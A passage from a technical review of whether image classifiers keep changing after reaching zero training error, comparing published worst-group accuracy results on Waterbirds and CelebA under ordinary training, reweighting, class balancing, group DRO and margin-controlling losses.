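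With Adam, rounding can also cause sudden jumps in the weights. While all examples in a batch are past the threshold, the average squared gradient decays toward zero. If a few examples then drop back below it, Adam divides their gradients by a very small number and takes a large step. In one modular-arithmetic task without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy fall from 61% to 23% after such a step. With a corrected loss function, test accuracy kept rising and reached 85%. Numerical error, rather than overfitting, can thus cause a sudden fall in accuracy after training error reaches zero.

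Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion even when the loss gradient is exactly zero. This leaves b/a unchanged at first, but it also reduces the margins, which can bring the loss gradient back. The effect was negligible in the Waterbirds runs with AdamW. At the reported settings, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by less than 0.001% over all 100 epochs.

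## Worst-group accuracy when ordinary training continues

Small gradients can still move a network's weights, so worst-group accuracy could keep changing long after the network has fitted its training set. Published ERM runs on Waterbirds and CelebA only partly show whether it does. Worst-group accuracy rises a great deal between the first and last epochs, but researchers rarely report when training error reached zero, and only gains after that point are evidence that the weights haven't frozen. In the best-documented runs, worst-group accuracy neither clearly recovers nor collapses after training error reaches zero, though there are signs of a small decline on CelebA.

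### From the first epoch to the last

The most complete figures come from the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained it using SGD with a batch size of 128, a momentum of 0.9 (each update carries over 90% of the previous one), a weight decay of 0.0001 and no data augmentation. They kept the learning rate fixed at 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA, so a falling learning rate could not explain a flat curve late in these runs. Later work, such as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), used the same settings.

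They also trained some networks for a single epoch and others with much stronger weight decay (1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA) and a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Dataset | Training | Worst training group | Worst test group | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | 300 epochs | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
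| CelebA | 1 epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | 50 epochs | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |

After one epoch, the Waterbirds network behaves almost like a classifier that uses only the background, which would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. One epoch is only 38 updates on Waterbirds but about 1,270 on CelebA, which may be why worst-group accuracy on CelebA is already 25% by that point. Worst-group accuracy then rises by 53 percentage points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA.

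Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably came before zero training error, since the network had fitted only 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land after one epoch. Sagawa and colleagues do not report when it had fitted the rest, or the test accuracy at that point, so we cannot tell how much of the 53-point gain came before then.

The CelebA run may include no training after zero training error. At epoch 50, when the run ended, training accuracy on the 1,387 blond men was 99.9%, which means that the network still misclassified one or two of them. It had fitted the training set for practical purposes, but it had not strictly reached zero training error.

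The runs with strong weight decay give some idea of how much fitting the minority group helps on test images. On Waterbirds, the strongly regularized network fitted 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and correctly classified about 137 of the 642 in the test set. The network with default settings fitted all 56 and got about 385 right. On CelebA, the strongly regularized network fitted about 560 blond men and got 68 of the 180 test images right. The default network fitted about 1,386 but got only 74 right.

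This comparison is rough because the learning rates also differ, but it suggests that the CelebA network memorized most of the additional men instead of learning to recognize blond hair on men in general. Memorized examples saturate without reducing the spurious weight much, so there is little reason to expect worst-group accuracy to recover through further training on them.

### How noisy a worst-group accuracy is

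A change after zero training error could easily be too small to see. With a momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as the learning rate alone would, so 300 epochs on Waterbirds correspond to about 114 units of t in the linear model. In the four-point example with noisy test inputs (σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95), minority accuracy rises by 2.3 points in the second half of such a run, between t = 57 and t = 114. On Waterbirds, that would be 15 of the 642 test images, though a ResNet-50 need not behave like a classifier with two weights.

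Sagawa and colleagues give standard deviations of 1.9 points for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA. These account only for the error from having a limited number of test images. Two checkpoints from the same run are evaluated on the same images, so part of this error cancels in a comparison between them.

Randomness in training does not average out. With 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, about 22% of batches of 128 contain none of them, and most of the others contain one or two. While these images still have a noticeable loss, the network can come to rely more on the background for a few updates and then be sharply corrected. Accuracy on the corresponding test group therefore depends on when training stops. Pham and colleagues averaged each group's error over the last ten epochs to reduce this noise.

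A model can have high average accuracy and still perform poorly on its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ERM achieves 98.1% ± 0.2 average accuracy and 70.7% ± 3.3 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 95.3% ± 0.1 and 44.9% ± 5.3 on CelebA. If these ranges describe repeated runs, as is usual, worst-group accuracy varies much more between runs than average accuracy on both datasets.

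On Waterbirds, the worst group can also change. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports ERM accuracies of 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 73.3% for landbirds on water. When two groups are this close, a small fluctuation determines which is worst, and the lower of the two noisy measurements tends to fall below the true accuracy of either group. CelebA does not have this problem, since accuracy in the paper's ERM run was 47.2% for blond men and 89.1% for blond women, the next-worst group.

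Training settings matter even more than random variation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) compares ERM on CelebA at various learning rates and weight decays, and only two combinations exceed 60% accuracy on the worst test group. The gap between 60% and the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues report is larger than any change one could reasonably expect late in training. The 2023 paper also reports wrong labels in CelebA. A network can usually fit a mislabeled face only by memorizing it, which is another reason to be cautious about the last few training errors.

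### Best epoch against last epoch

Many researchers evaluate the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. If this model also has higher worst-group accuracy on test images than the model from the final epoch, accuracy may have declined between the two epochs.

Sagawa and colleagues searched over several weight decays and all epochs. The best ERM networks reached worst-group accuracies of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% at the end of the standard runs. These gains amount to 24 more test images of waterbirds on land and 12 more of blond men classified correctly.

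A different weight decay is unlikely to explain the best networks' advantage. Liu and colleagues repeated the search using Sagawa and colleagues' code and the same combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and ERM performed best on both datasets with the default weight decay of 0.0001.

On CelebA, their selected settings match the standard run of Sagawa and colleagues in every listed respect, including the batch size and the limit of 50 epochs. Their best epoch scored 47.2%, classifying one fewer blond man correctly than that run's best epoch and 11 more than its last. Results from two separately trained networks therefore suggest that accuracy peaked at about 47% and then fell by six or seven points.

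Much of this fall from 47.8% to 41.1% could be noise. If accuracy on blond men only fluctuated around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 50 independent readings would be about 6.7 points above that level on average, which matches the gap. Noise probably explains less than the full gap, because neighboring epochs are not independent and researchers pick the best epoch on validation images rather than test images.

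It is also unclear when worst-group accuracy peaked. The peak may have come while the network was still fitting the last blond men in the training set, in which case the decline would have begun before the stage that the freezing argument describes.

The evidence for Waterbirds is less consistent. Liu and colleagues' best epoch scored 72.6%, nearly nine points above Sagawa and colleagues' best. The listed settings differ only in batch size, which was 64 for Liu and colleagues and 128 for Sagawa and colleagues. Either this difference or chance changed the result by about 57 test images, more than twice the gap between the best and the last epoch.

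Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates per epoch. If worst-group accuracy recovers slowly, more updates at the same learning rate should raise it, which is consistent with the higher score. The score could also be higher because smaller batches make the gradients noisier, which can change the solution a network finds.

### Networks stopped before they fit the minority

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, trains a first network with ERM, collects the training images it misclassifies, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The first network must not reach zero training error, because there would then be no misclassified images to collect.

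The first network trained for 60 epochs on Waterbirds, chosen from 40, 50 and 60, and for one epoch on CelebA, chosen from one and two. Both runs used strong weight decay and a learning rate of 0.00001. The Waterbirds network still misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, and the CelebA network misclassified about 95% of the blond men in its training set. With such settings, even 60 epochs can leave a network far from the point where freezing could begin, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how saturated a network is.

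The errors on Waterbirds also complicate the reading of early accuracy. From the published rates for each group, the first network made about 256 errors on the training set:

| Group | Training images | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 |

More than half of the errors are on waterbirds over water, where the background supports the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that these errors occur because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. A network that predicts "landbird" too often will do badly on waterbirds over land even if it doesn't use the background. Part of the early gain in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from the network predicting "landbird" less often, not from a change in the relative spurious weight.

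They also varied the length of the first stage from 20 to 100 epochs. The second network did best when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs. It did worse when the first trained longer, because its errors became less informative. This is consistent with the first network continuing to fit minority images, but the curve shows the second network's accuracy, not that of ERM itself.

### Longer runs and other networks

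LaBonte and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-V2 for about 15,000 updates on Waterbirds and about 102,000 on CelebA, compared with about 11,400 and 63,600 in the standard runs of Sagawa and colleagues.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the decline they saw on CelebA to class balancing, an explanation that holds only if the unbalanced network they plotted for comparison did not collapse in the same way. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large decline under plain ERM, even in a long run, but weaker evidence against the six-point fall suggested by comparing the best and last epochs.

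A flat curve in these runs would not prove freezing either, because of the falling learning rate described earlier.

Pretraining affects the result more than any of these choices. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) trained a small convolutional network from scratch on Waterbirds for 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every weight decay they tested from 0.0001 to 1. However, they used several seeds at only one setting, and they contradict themselves on whether shortcut solutions have the larger norm.

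Worst-group accuracy varies widely even among pretrained networks. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, while a large ConvNeXt pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 88.9%. On CelebA, the best model reached only 51%. A high final accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore be due more to pretraining than to how long the network trained on the dataset.

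Final worst-group accuracy is also an uncertain measure of what a network learned from the background. Zaazou and Thomas (*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, 2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on Waterbirds without any training on the dataset. It scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group. CLIP cannot have learned the 95% correlation from the Waterbirds training set, yet its worst-group accuracy is lower than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured after 300 epochs. CLIP may have picked up a similar bias from its own training data, or some of the birds may be hard for it to classify.

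### Changes in the features and in the last layer

If worst-group accuracy changes late in training, either the features or the way the last layer weighs them must have changed. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by retraining only the last layer on held-out images, with the same number from each group. This raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. Training length made little difference to the accuracy after retraining. The workshop abstract of *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* also concludes that long training generally does not improve the learned features.

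Late changes in ordinary worst-group accuracy therefore probably come mostly from the last layer. That layer is a linear classifier, so the linear models are more relevant to such large networks than they might seem. They are still only approximate, because the features keep changing slightly during training.

Most of the core feature on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only a new last layer on balanced data, without first training the network on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was trained on Waterbirds first. The network of Sagawa and colleagues, which scored 6.7% after one epoch, therefore very likely had usable bird features already but gave them too little weight. This makes it less likely that poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from a failure to learn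 the core feature, at least in pretrained networks.

Izmailov and colleagues also checked whether networks forget the spurious feature, by fitting a last layer to predict it. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many models during training, but on Waterbirds there was no consistent trend for the background. The CelebA result suggests partial forgetting in real networks, but it compares the pretrained network with the finished one, so most of the change could have happened before the network fitted its training set.

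Weight decay can keep changing the last layer after the loss has saturated. Izmailov and colleagues compared weight decay settings for a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy was lowest without weight decay, about 5 points below the best setting. They suggest that strong weight decay makes the last layer rely less on the spurious feature. However, 5 points correspond to nine blond men in the test set, which is roughly the variation expected between repeated runs. Each network also used its weight decay setting from the start of training, so the difference may have arisen long before saturation.

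### Standstill, recovery or decline in each run

To settle the question, researchers would need to save a checkpoint when training error first reaches zero and continue training at a constant learning rate, using several seeds. They could also paste all 1,284 test waterbirds onto land backgrounds, which would double the size of the worst group, and track each bird's score on both backgrounds.

The published runs fall short of this, so most of them cannot be assigned to a single outcome. Every network below except Truong and Truong's began with pretrained weights.

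| Run | Network and training | Zero training error | Worst-group test accuracy | Outcome afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, SGD, weight decay 0.0001, 300 epochs | Reached at an unreported epoch | 6.7% at epoch 1, 63.7% at best epoch, 60.0% at end | Undecidable |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | ResNet-50, SGD, weight decay 0.0001, 50 epochs | Almost reached by epoch 50 | 25.0% at epoch 1, 47.8% at best epoch, 41.1% at end | Undecidable, with signs of decline |
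| Liu and colleagues, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, SGD, weight decay 0.0001, up to 300 epochs | – | 72.6% at best epoch | Undecidable |
| Liu and colleagues, CelebA | ResNet-50, SGD, weight decay 0.0001, up to 50 epochs | – | 47.2% at best epoch | Undecidable |
| Izmailov and colleagues, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | – | 68.8% after training | Undecidable |
| LaBonte and colleagues, Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-V2 Base, AdamW, weight decay 0.0001, 100 epochs | Reached | Plotted as a curve | Undecidable |
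| LaBonte and colleagues, CelebA | ConvNeXt-V2 Base, AdamW, weight decay 0.0001, 20 epochs | Not reached with every seed | Plotted as a curve | No collapse, otherwise undecidable |
| Truong and Truong, Waterbirds | Small convolutional network, AdamW, weight decay 0.0001 to 1, 100 epochs | – | 7.2% to 9.3% at end | Undecidable |

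## Long training with class balancing or reweighting

Published runs of ordinary training do not settle whether worst-group accuracy still changes after training error reaches zero. Weighted training is a better test because researchers can train several networks on the same images with different loss weights and check whether the resulting differences last. In some of these experiments the differences fade over hundreds of epochs, so the networks must have kept changing. On CelebA, long training with balanced classes can also sharply reduce worst-group accuracy.

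### What a constant weight can still change

Suppose each minority example counts w times in the loss. Under the exponential loss, its gradient factor becomes

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the example's margin m. For blond men to count as much in total as non-blond women in CelebA, each blond man needs a weight of about 52, which subtracts only 3.9 from his margin. A difference of 3.9 matters a great deal while margins are around 5, and much less once they have grown to 50.

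Loss weights introduced only after saturation should have little effect, because they multiply gradients close to zero. Weights applied from the start are a better test of whether the network freezes at saturation, since they influence it while its gradients are still large. A frozen network would keep whatever effect the weights had had by then, while one that kept moving would gradually lose it, because the max-margin solution does not depend on the weights.

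The effect of reweighting can fade very slowly, as in the four-point example. With p = 0.95 and equal total weight on the majority and the minority, the spurious weight b stays at zero throughout training. Without reweighting, b/a falls from 0.37 at t = 100 to 0.18 at t = 10,000, so training a hundred times as long only reduces the difference between the two classifiers by about half.

### Differently weighted networks that become alike

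Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They used 17 class weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate.

Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images a network labeled "dog". By the end, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones on this measure. The weightings also tended to agree on individual images, with an average of 82% of the 17 giving a test image the same label. Among networks that shared a weighting but had different random starting points, the average was 78%. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine networks.

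Byrd and Lipton report that the networks began to converge long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. They saw the same delay when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Researchers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with extreme class weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. This delay is strong evidence against the argument that networks generally freeze after reaching zero training error. It is weaker evidence about spurious features, because the experiments varied only the weight of whole classes.

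Weight decay preserved some of the importance weights' effect, as did batch normalization (a rescaling of activations inside the network) in a ResNet. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that weight decay keeps the network away from the large-norm solutions in which support vectors dominate the loss, but they have no firm explanation for the effect of batch normalization. The ResNets that researchers train on Waterbirds and CelebA normally use both weight decay and batch normalization, so importance weights may lose only part of their effect in these models.

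When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images from one class, the network still favored the other class after long training, and reweighting the loss did not correct this. Both results agree with the max-margin theory.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained the fading effect of importance weights by gradient descent's tendency toward large margins. The weights can still matter in a run of finite length. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their influence then depends on how they affect the margin and how well they match the training data to the target distribution.

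### Group weights once every group is fitted

Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm for training *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) models, which are trained to minimize the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is higher. Once every group's loss is near zero, the group weights barely change, so group DRO becomes nearly the same as training with constant weights.

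They trained group DRO with the same settings as their ERM networks:

| Dataset | Group DRO training | Worst training group | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 epoch | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds | 300 epochs | 100% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 1 epoch | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | 50 epochs | 100% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 93.4% | 86.7% |

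On CelebA, worst-group accuracy falls by 47 points between the first epoch and the last, ending at 41.1%, the same as the ERM network. If blond men are the worst group at the end, as they are under ERM, the network misclassifies at least 85 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than it did after the first epoch. Some of this fall probably happened before the network reached zero training error, because after one epoch it had not yet fit about 15% of its worst training group.

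Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM once the training loss vanishes. In their own Waterbirds result, however, group DRO finished 17 points above ERM, a difference of about 109 test images if waterbirds on land are the worst group. This result is consistent with a network that stopped changing while it still had the benefit of its early weights, or with one that was slowly losing that benefit. Longer training does not explain why the effect disappeared on CelebA, because the CelebA run was shorter. Measured by learning rate and momentum as before, it covers about 64 units of t, compared with 114 for the Waterbirds run.

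With strong weight decay, the network never fits the worst group completely, so the loss on that group remains substantial and reweighting it still affects training. Worst-group accuracy then stays above 84% on both datasets.

### Early stopping and the length of an epoch

Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the decline in a linear classifier. Their data contain a core feature, a spurious feature four times as large, and 1,200 noise features that differ from example to example. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label is 0.8 (p = 0.9). A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify about one example in 100 billion.

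Even so, ERM used the spurious feature for the majority and memorized the minority through the noise. When every group was sampled equally often, worst-group accuracy was good at first but deteriorated with more training. Memorization requires only small weights because the noise vectors are long. An example's noise vector has a squared length of about 10,800, so giving that example a margin of 1 through its own noise adds only about 1/10,800 to the squared weight norm. Doing the same for all examples through the core feature adds about 1. For a small dataset, the max-margin solution therefore relies little on the core feature, however the groups are weighted.

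They then trained ResNet-50s for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, and selected the settings and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Best epoch, Waterbirds | Worst test group | Best epoch, CelebA | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 257 | 85.5% | 40 | 79.7% |
| Equal sampling of classes | 109 | 86.1% | 19 | 82.9% |
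| Equal sampling of groups | 3 | 87.6% | 6 | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | 6 | 87.1% | 15 | 86.9% |
| Equal-sized groups by removing images | 175 | 89.1% | 8 | 85.6% |

Equal sampling and group DRO tended to peak early and then decline, while removing images gave a stable curve. But the epochs are not comparable, because the Waterbirds training set has only 224 images after removal, so 360 epochs process about as many images as 17 ordinary epochs. Over 360 epochs, each waterbird on land appears 360 times after removal, compared with about 7,700 times under equal sampling of groups. The stable curve may therefore be partly due to much shorter training.

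Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much worst-group accuracy falls without early stopping and strong weight decay. Averaged over four datasets, it fell by 12 points with equal sampling of groups and by 1.5 points with removing images. It also fell by 9.4 points with ERM, so most of the drop from long, weakly regularized training does not depend on weighting the groups.

### A fairness penalty that switches itself off

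A penalty on unequal treatment of groups can also vanish during training. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied MinDiff, a fairness method in the TensorFlow library. On CelebA, MinDiff adds a loss term that measures the difference between the network's output distributions for blond men and blond women. They varied the width of a ResNet and measured the gap between the two groups' test error rates.

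| Network width | Fits the training set | Test gap without penalty | Test gap with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 points | 41.3 points |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

In a network large enough to fit the training set, the training loss and the training gap reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. By then the network assigned nearly the same high probability of "blond" to every blond person in the training set, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce. The gap on test images was still more than 40 points. Of all the experiments with weights or penalties, this one comes closest to premise 4 of the freezing argument, that the corrective gradient disappears while the network still treats the groups very differently.

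The network itself may not have stopped changing. The penalty was active for the first 20,000 steps, and a frozen network would have kept any benefit from them. Veldanda and colleagues chose separate decision thresholds for men and women to keep the gap within 10 points, then compared the remaining test error. For the widest network with the strongest penalty, early stopping lowered this error from 6.1% to 4.7%. Later training may therefore have undone an earlier benefit, although early stopping might have helped without the penalty too. Flooding, which keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen level, worked equally well on CelebA but had only a small effect on Waterbirds.

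### The decline on CelebA

Practitioners often balance classes without balancing groups, because they know each example's label but not its spurious feature. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that worst-group accuracy decreased during training on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. In a 2024 follow-up, LaBonte and colleagues describe a dramatic fall on CelebA in the same experiments and attribute both declines to class balancing.

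The 2023 networks still benefited from balancing at the end of training. After 20 epochs on CelebA, a class-balanced ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 44.1% for an unbalanced one. The 2024 runs used smaller batches and made about three times as many updates. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing the classes:

- *Upsampling* draws blond and non-blond faces equally often.
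- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on each blond face by 5.7, the ratio of non-blond to blond faces.
- *Subsetting* removes non-blond faces at random until the classes have the same size.

Upsampling and upweighting led to what LaBonte and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse" on CelebA and CivilComments. The networks ended up no better on the worst group than networks trained without class balancing, so the 22-point advantage from 2023 disappeared. Longer training may not be the only cause, because the main 2024 network was a ConvNeXt-V2 trained with AdamW, while the 2023 network was a ResNet-50 trained with SGD. But a ResNet and a Swin Transformer also collapsed on CelebA in the 2024 experiments.

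LaBonte and colleagues plot the declines and give numbers only for the best methods. Subsetting did best on CelebA, with an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. They also tested a mixture method, which removes some images from the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. On CelebA it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, upsampling did not collapse and reached 79.9%, close to the 81.1% of the best mixture. Subsetting did badly because the larger class, landbirds, contains a small minority group. Reducing 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. CelebA has no such group in its larger class, so subsetting keeps all 1,387 blond men and removes only images from two large groups.

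### Overfitting or a fading class weight

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the collapse comes from overfitting to blond men, whose images upsampling repeats far more often.

| Method on CelebA | Distinct non-blond images | Blond men as share of each batch | Appearances of each blond man in 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 138,503 | 0.9% | 20 |
| Upsampling | 138,503 | 2.9% | 67 |
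| Subsetting | 24,267 | 2.9% | 20 |

Several results fit this explanation. Early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, and the mixture method, which repeats blond faces less, makes it less severe. The 2023 experiments also suggest that the networks had overfitted to their training images. When LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar retrained the last layer of a class-balanced network on its own training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA hardly changed, at 66.9%. When they set aside 5% of the training images and retrained the last layer on those, it reached 73.0%, though this is slightly optimistic because it is the best result from four ways of splitting the data.

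However, repetition alone is not enough to cause a collapse. In 100 epochs of upsampling on Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 215 times, more than three times as often as each image of a blond man in the CelebA run, and there are only 56 such waterbird images to memorize.

The fading that Byrd and Lipton observed is another possible explanation. Class balancing initially makes the network more likely to predict "blond", which improves accuracy on blond men. As this effect fades, the network approaches the solution it would have reached without balancing. This would explain why the collapse ends near the unbalanced level. It would also explain why subsetting keeps its advantage even though its batches have the same group proportions as upsampled ones, since only subsetting changes which images are in the training set.

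Losing the effect of class balancing could be enough to explain the collapse. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar also retrained the last layer of class-balanced networks on images from the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.7% when they balanced the classes during retraining and 41.9% when they did not. Retraining on new images was therefore not enough to help blond men without class balancing.

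Fading alone implies only that balanced and unbalanced networks become alike. The balanced network gets worse only if the solution they both approach is bad for blond men. This is plausible because the network can memorize the blond men in its training set, and the much larger non-blond class probably contains more extreme examples, which push the decision boundary toward the blond class.

Accuracy on blond women could help separate the two explanations. Overfitting to blond men should leave it mostly unchanged. If the effect of class balancing is fading, accuracy on blond women should fall too, while accuracy on non-blond faces rises. Both processes may be happening, and part of the decline may come before training error reaches zero, when the freezing argument does not yet apply.

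### Why a fall need not mean a larger spurious weight

A continuing fall after zero training error rules out a standstill of the whole network, but the spurious weight need not have grown. Besides memorization, the cause could be a change in how readily the network answers "blond". To model this, add a constant c to the linear score from the four-point example:

score = a × (core input) + b × (spurious input) + c

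For CelebA, let the core input be +1 for blond and −1 for non-blond faces, and the spurious input +1 for women and −1 for men. A larger c makes the classifier readier to answer "blond" for everyone. Under the exponential loss, b settles at

b* = ¼ ln[(blond women × non-blond men) / (blond men × non-blond women)]

where each name stands for the group's total weight in the loss. With the CelebA counts, b* is 0.68. Class balancing multiplies the weights of blond women and blond men by the same 5.7, which cancels in the fraction and leaves b* unchanged. The constant c, by contrast, settles at −0.38 with balancing and −1.25 without it. In this model, class balancing helps blond men entirely through c, so a network could lose the benefit without relying any more on gender.

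The network's scores on test images would show which of the two had changed. If c falls relative to the core weight, men's and women's scores fall by the same amount relative to the gap between blond and non-blond faces. If the relative spurious weight grows, men's scores fall and women's rise. If the network is only memorizing its training images in more detail, test scores could become less accurate with no consistent shift by gender.

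## Experiments that restore the gradient after or during saturation

If vanishing gradients keep a spurious weight in place, a loss with a sizable gradient at large margins should let training remove it. Several such losses exist, and some raise worst-group accuracy a great deal. But most also change the solution that training approaches, so a gain does not prove that saturation was the obstacle. Retraining the last layer of a finished network is another test, because it restores large gradients under the ordinary loss.

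### Losses with a gradient at large margins

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation*. It penalizes the network's squared output, which for two classes equals the squared margin. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* introduces three more losses with a similar effect and calls the family *margin control*. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) used a loss that always decreases as the margin grows, but whose gradient shrinks polynomially instead of exponentially.

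The table compares these losses for one example with a margin of 10, using illustrative parameter values. An upward push means gradient descent still raises the margin.

| Loss | Formula for margin m | Push on the margin at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.00005 upward |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.01 | logistic loss + (λ/2)m² | 0.10 downward |
| Marg-log, λ = 0.01 | logistic loss + λ log(1 + m²) | 0.002 downward |
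| σ-stitch, u = 3 | logistic loss of m up to u, and of 2u − m beyond u | 0.98 downward |
| σ-damp, T = 2 | logistic loss of m/(1 + exp(m/T)) | 0.013 downward |
| Polynomial tail, α = 1 | 1/m for m ≥ 1 | 0.01 upward |

Each loss with a downward push has its minimum at a finite margin. For spectral decoupling with λ = 0.01, this margin is 3.36. In the four-point example, the majority and the minority can both have that margin only if the spurious weight b is zero, so b settles at zero instead of 1.47. Squared loss removed the spurious weight for the same reason.

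The σ-damp loss is less suitable for a network that has already saturated. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T, and its gradient fades again at much larger margins. (The paper mistakenly gives this margin as 0.278T, which is the largest value of the damped margin.) With T = 1, the gradient that lowers a margin of 15 has a magnitude of only 0.000002.

The polynomial loss shows that a larger gradient is not enough to remove b. In the four-point example with α = 1, the ratio of the majority margin to the minority margin approaches the cube root of p/(1 − p), or 2.67 for p = 0.95. The relative spurious weight therefore settles at 0.45, but under the exponential loss it falls toward zero, though slowly. The polynomial loss preserves the majority's upward push on b as well as the minority's downward push. If each minority example is weighted 19 times as much, b settles at zero.

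Wang and colleagues designed their loss for use with such weights. They prove that on separable data, a linear classifier trained with it approaches the direction that minimizes the sum of wᵢ/mᵢ^α, where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin for a weight vector of length 1. The limiting direction therefore depends on the example weights, unlike under the logistic loss.

### Flooding

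Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed *flooding*, which replaces the average loss J of a batch with

|J − F| + F

where F is a chosen flood level. Training proceeds as usual while J is above F. Below F the gradient changes sign, so training raises the loss until it exceeds F again.

Flooding multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same +1 or −1, so it does not change the balance between majority and minority. In the four-point example with very small steps, the weights would stop where the loss first reaches the flood level F. With F = 0.0095, b/a would stay at 0.37, whereas ordinary training would keep lowering it. With larger steps, the weights drift while the loss hovers around F, but in this example b drifts toward b*, not toward zero.

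Ishida and colleagues tested flooding on handwritten characters, house numbers and small photographs. They did not test it on Waterbirds or CelebA, where Veldanda and colleagues had mixed results with it. On CIFAR-10, with data augmentation and a falling learning rate, flooding raised accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61%. Training accuracy often stayed at 100% at the best flood level, so keeping the loss above zero can help even when the network classifies every training example correctly.

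### Worst-group results

On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, averaged over ten runs. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. But Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant of the penalty, (λ/2)(ŷ − γ)², where ŷ is the network's output, and tuned λ and γ separately for each class to maximize worst-group accuracy. They chose λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond faces, and λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for the others.

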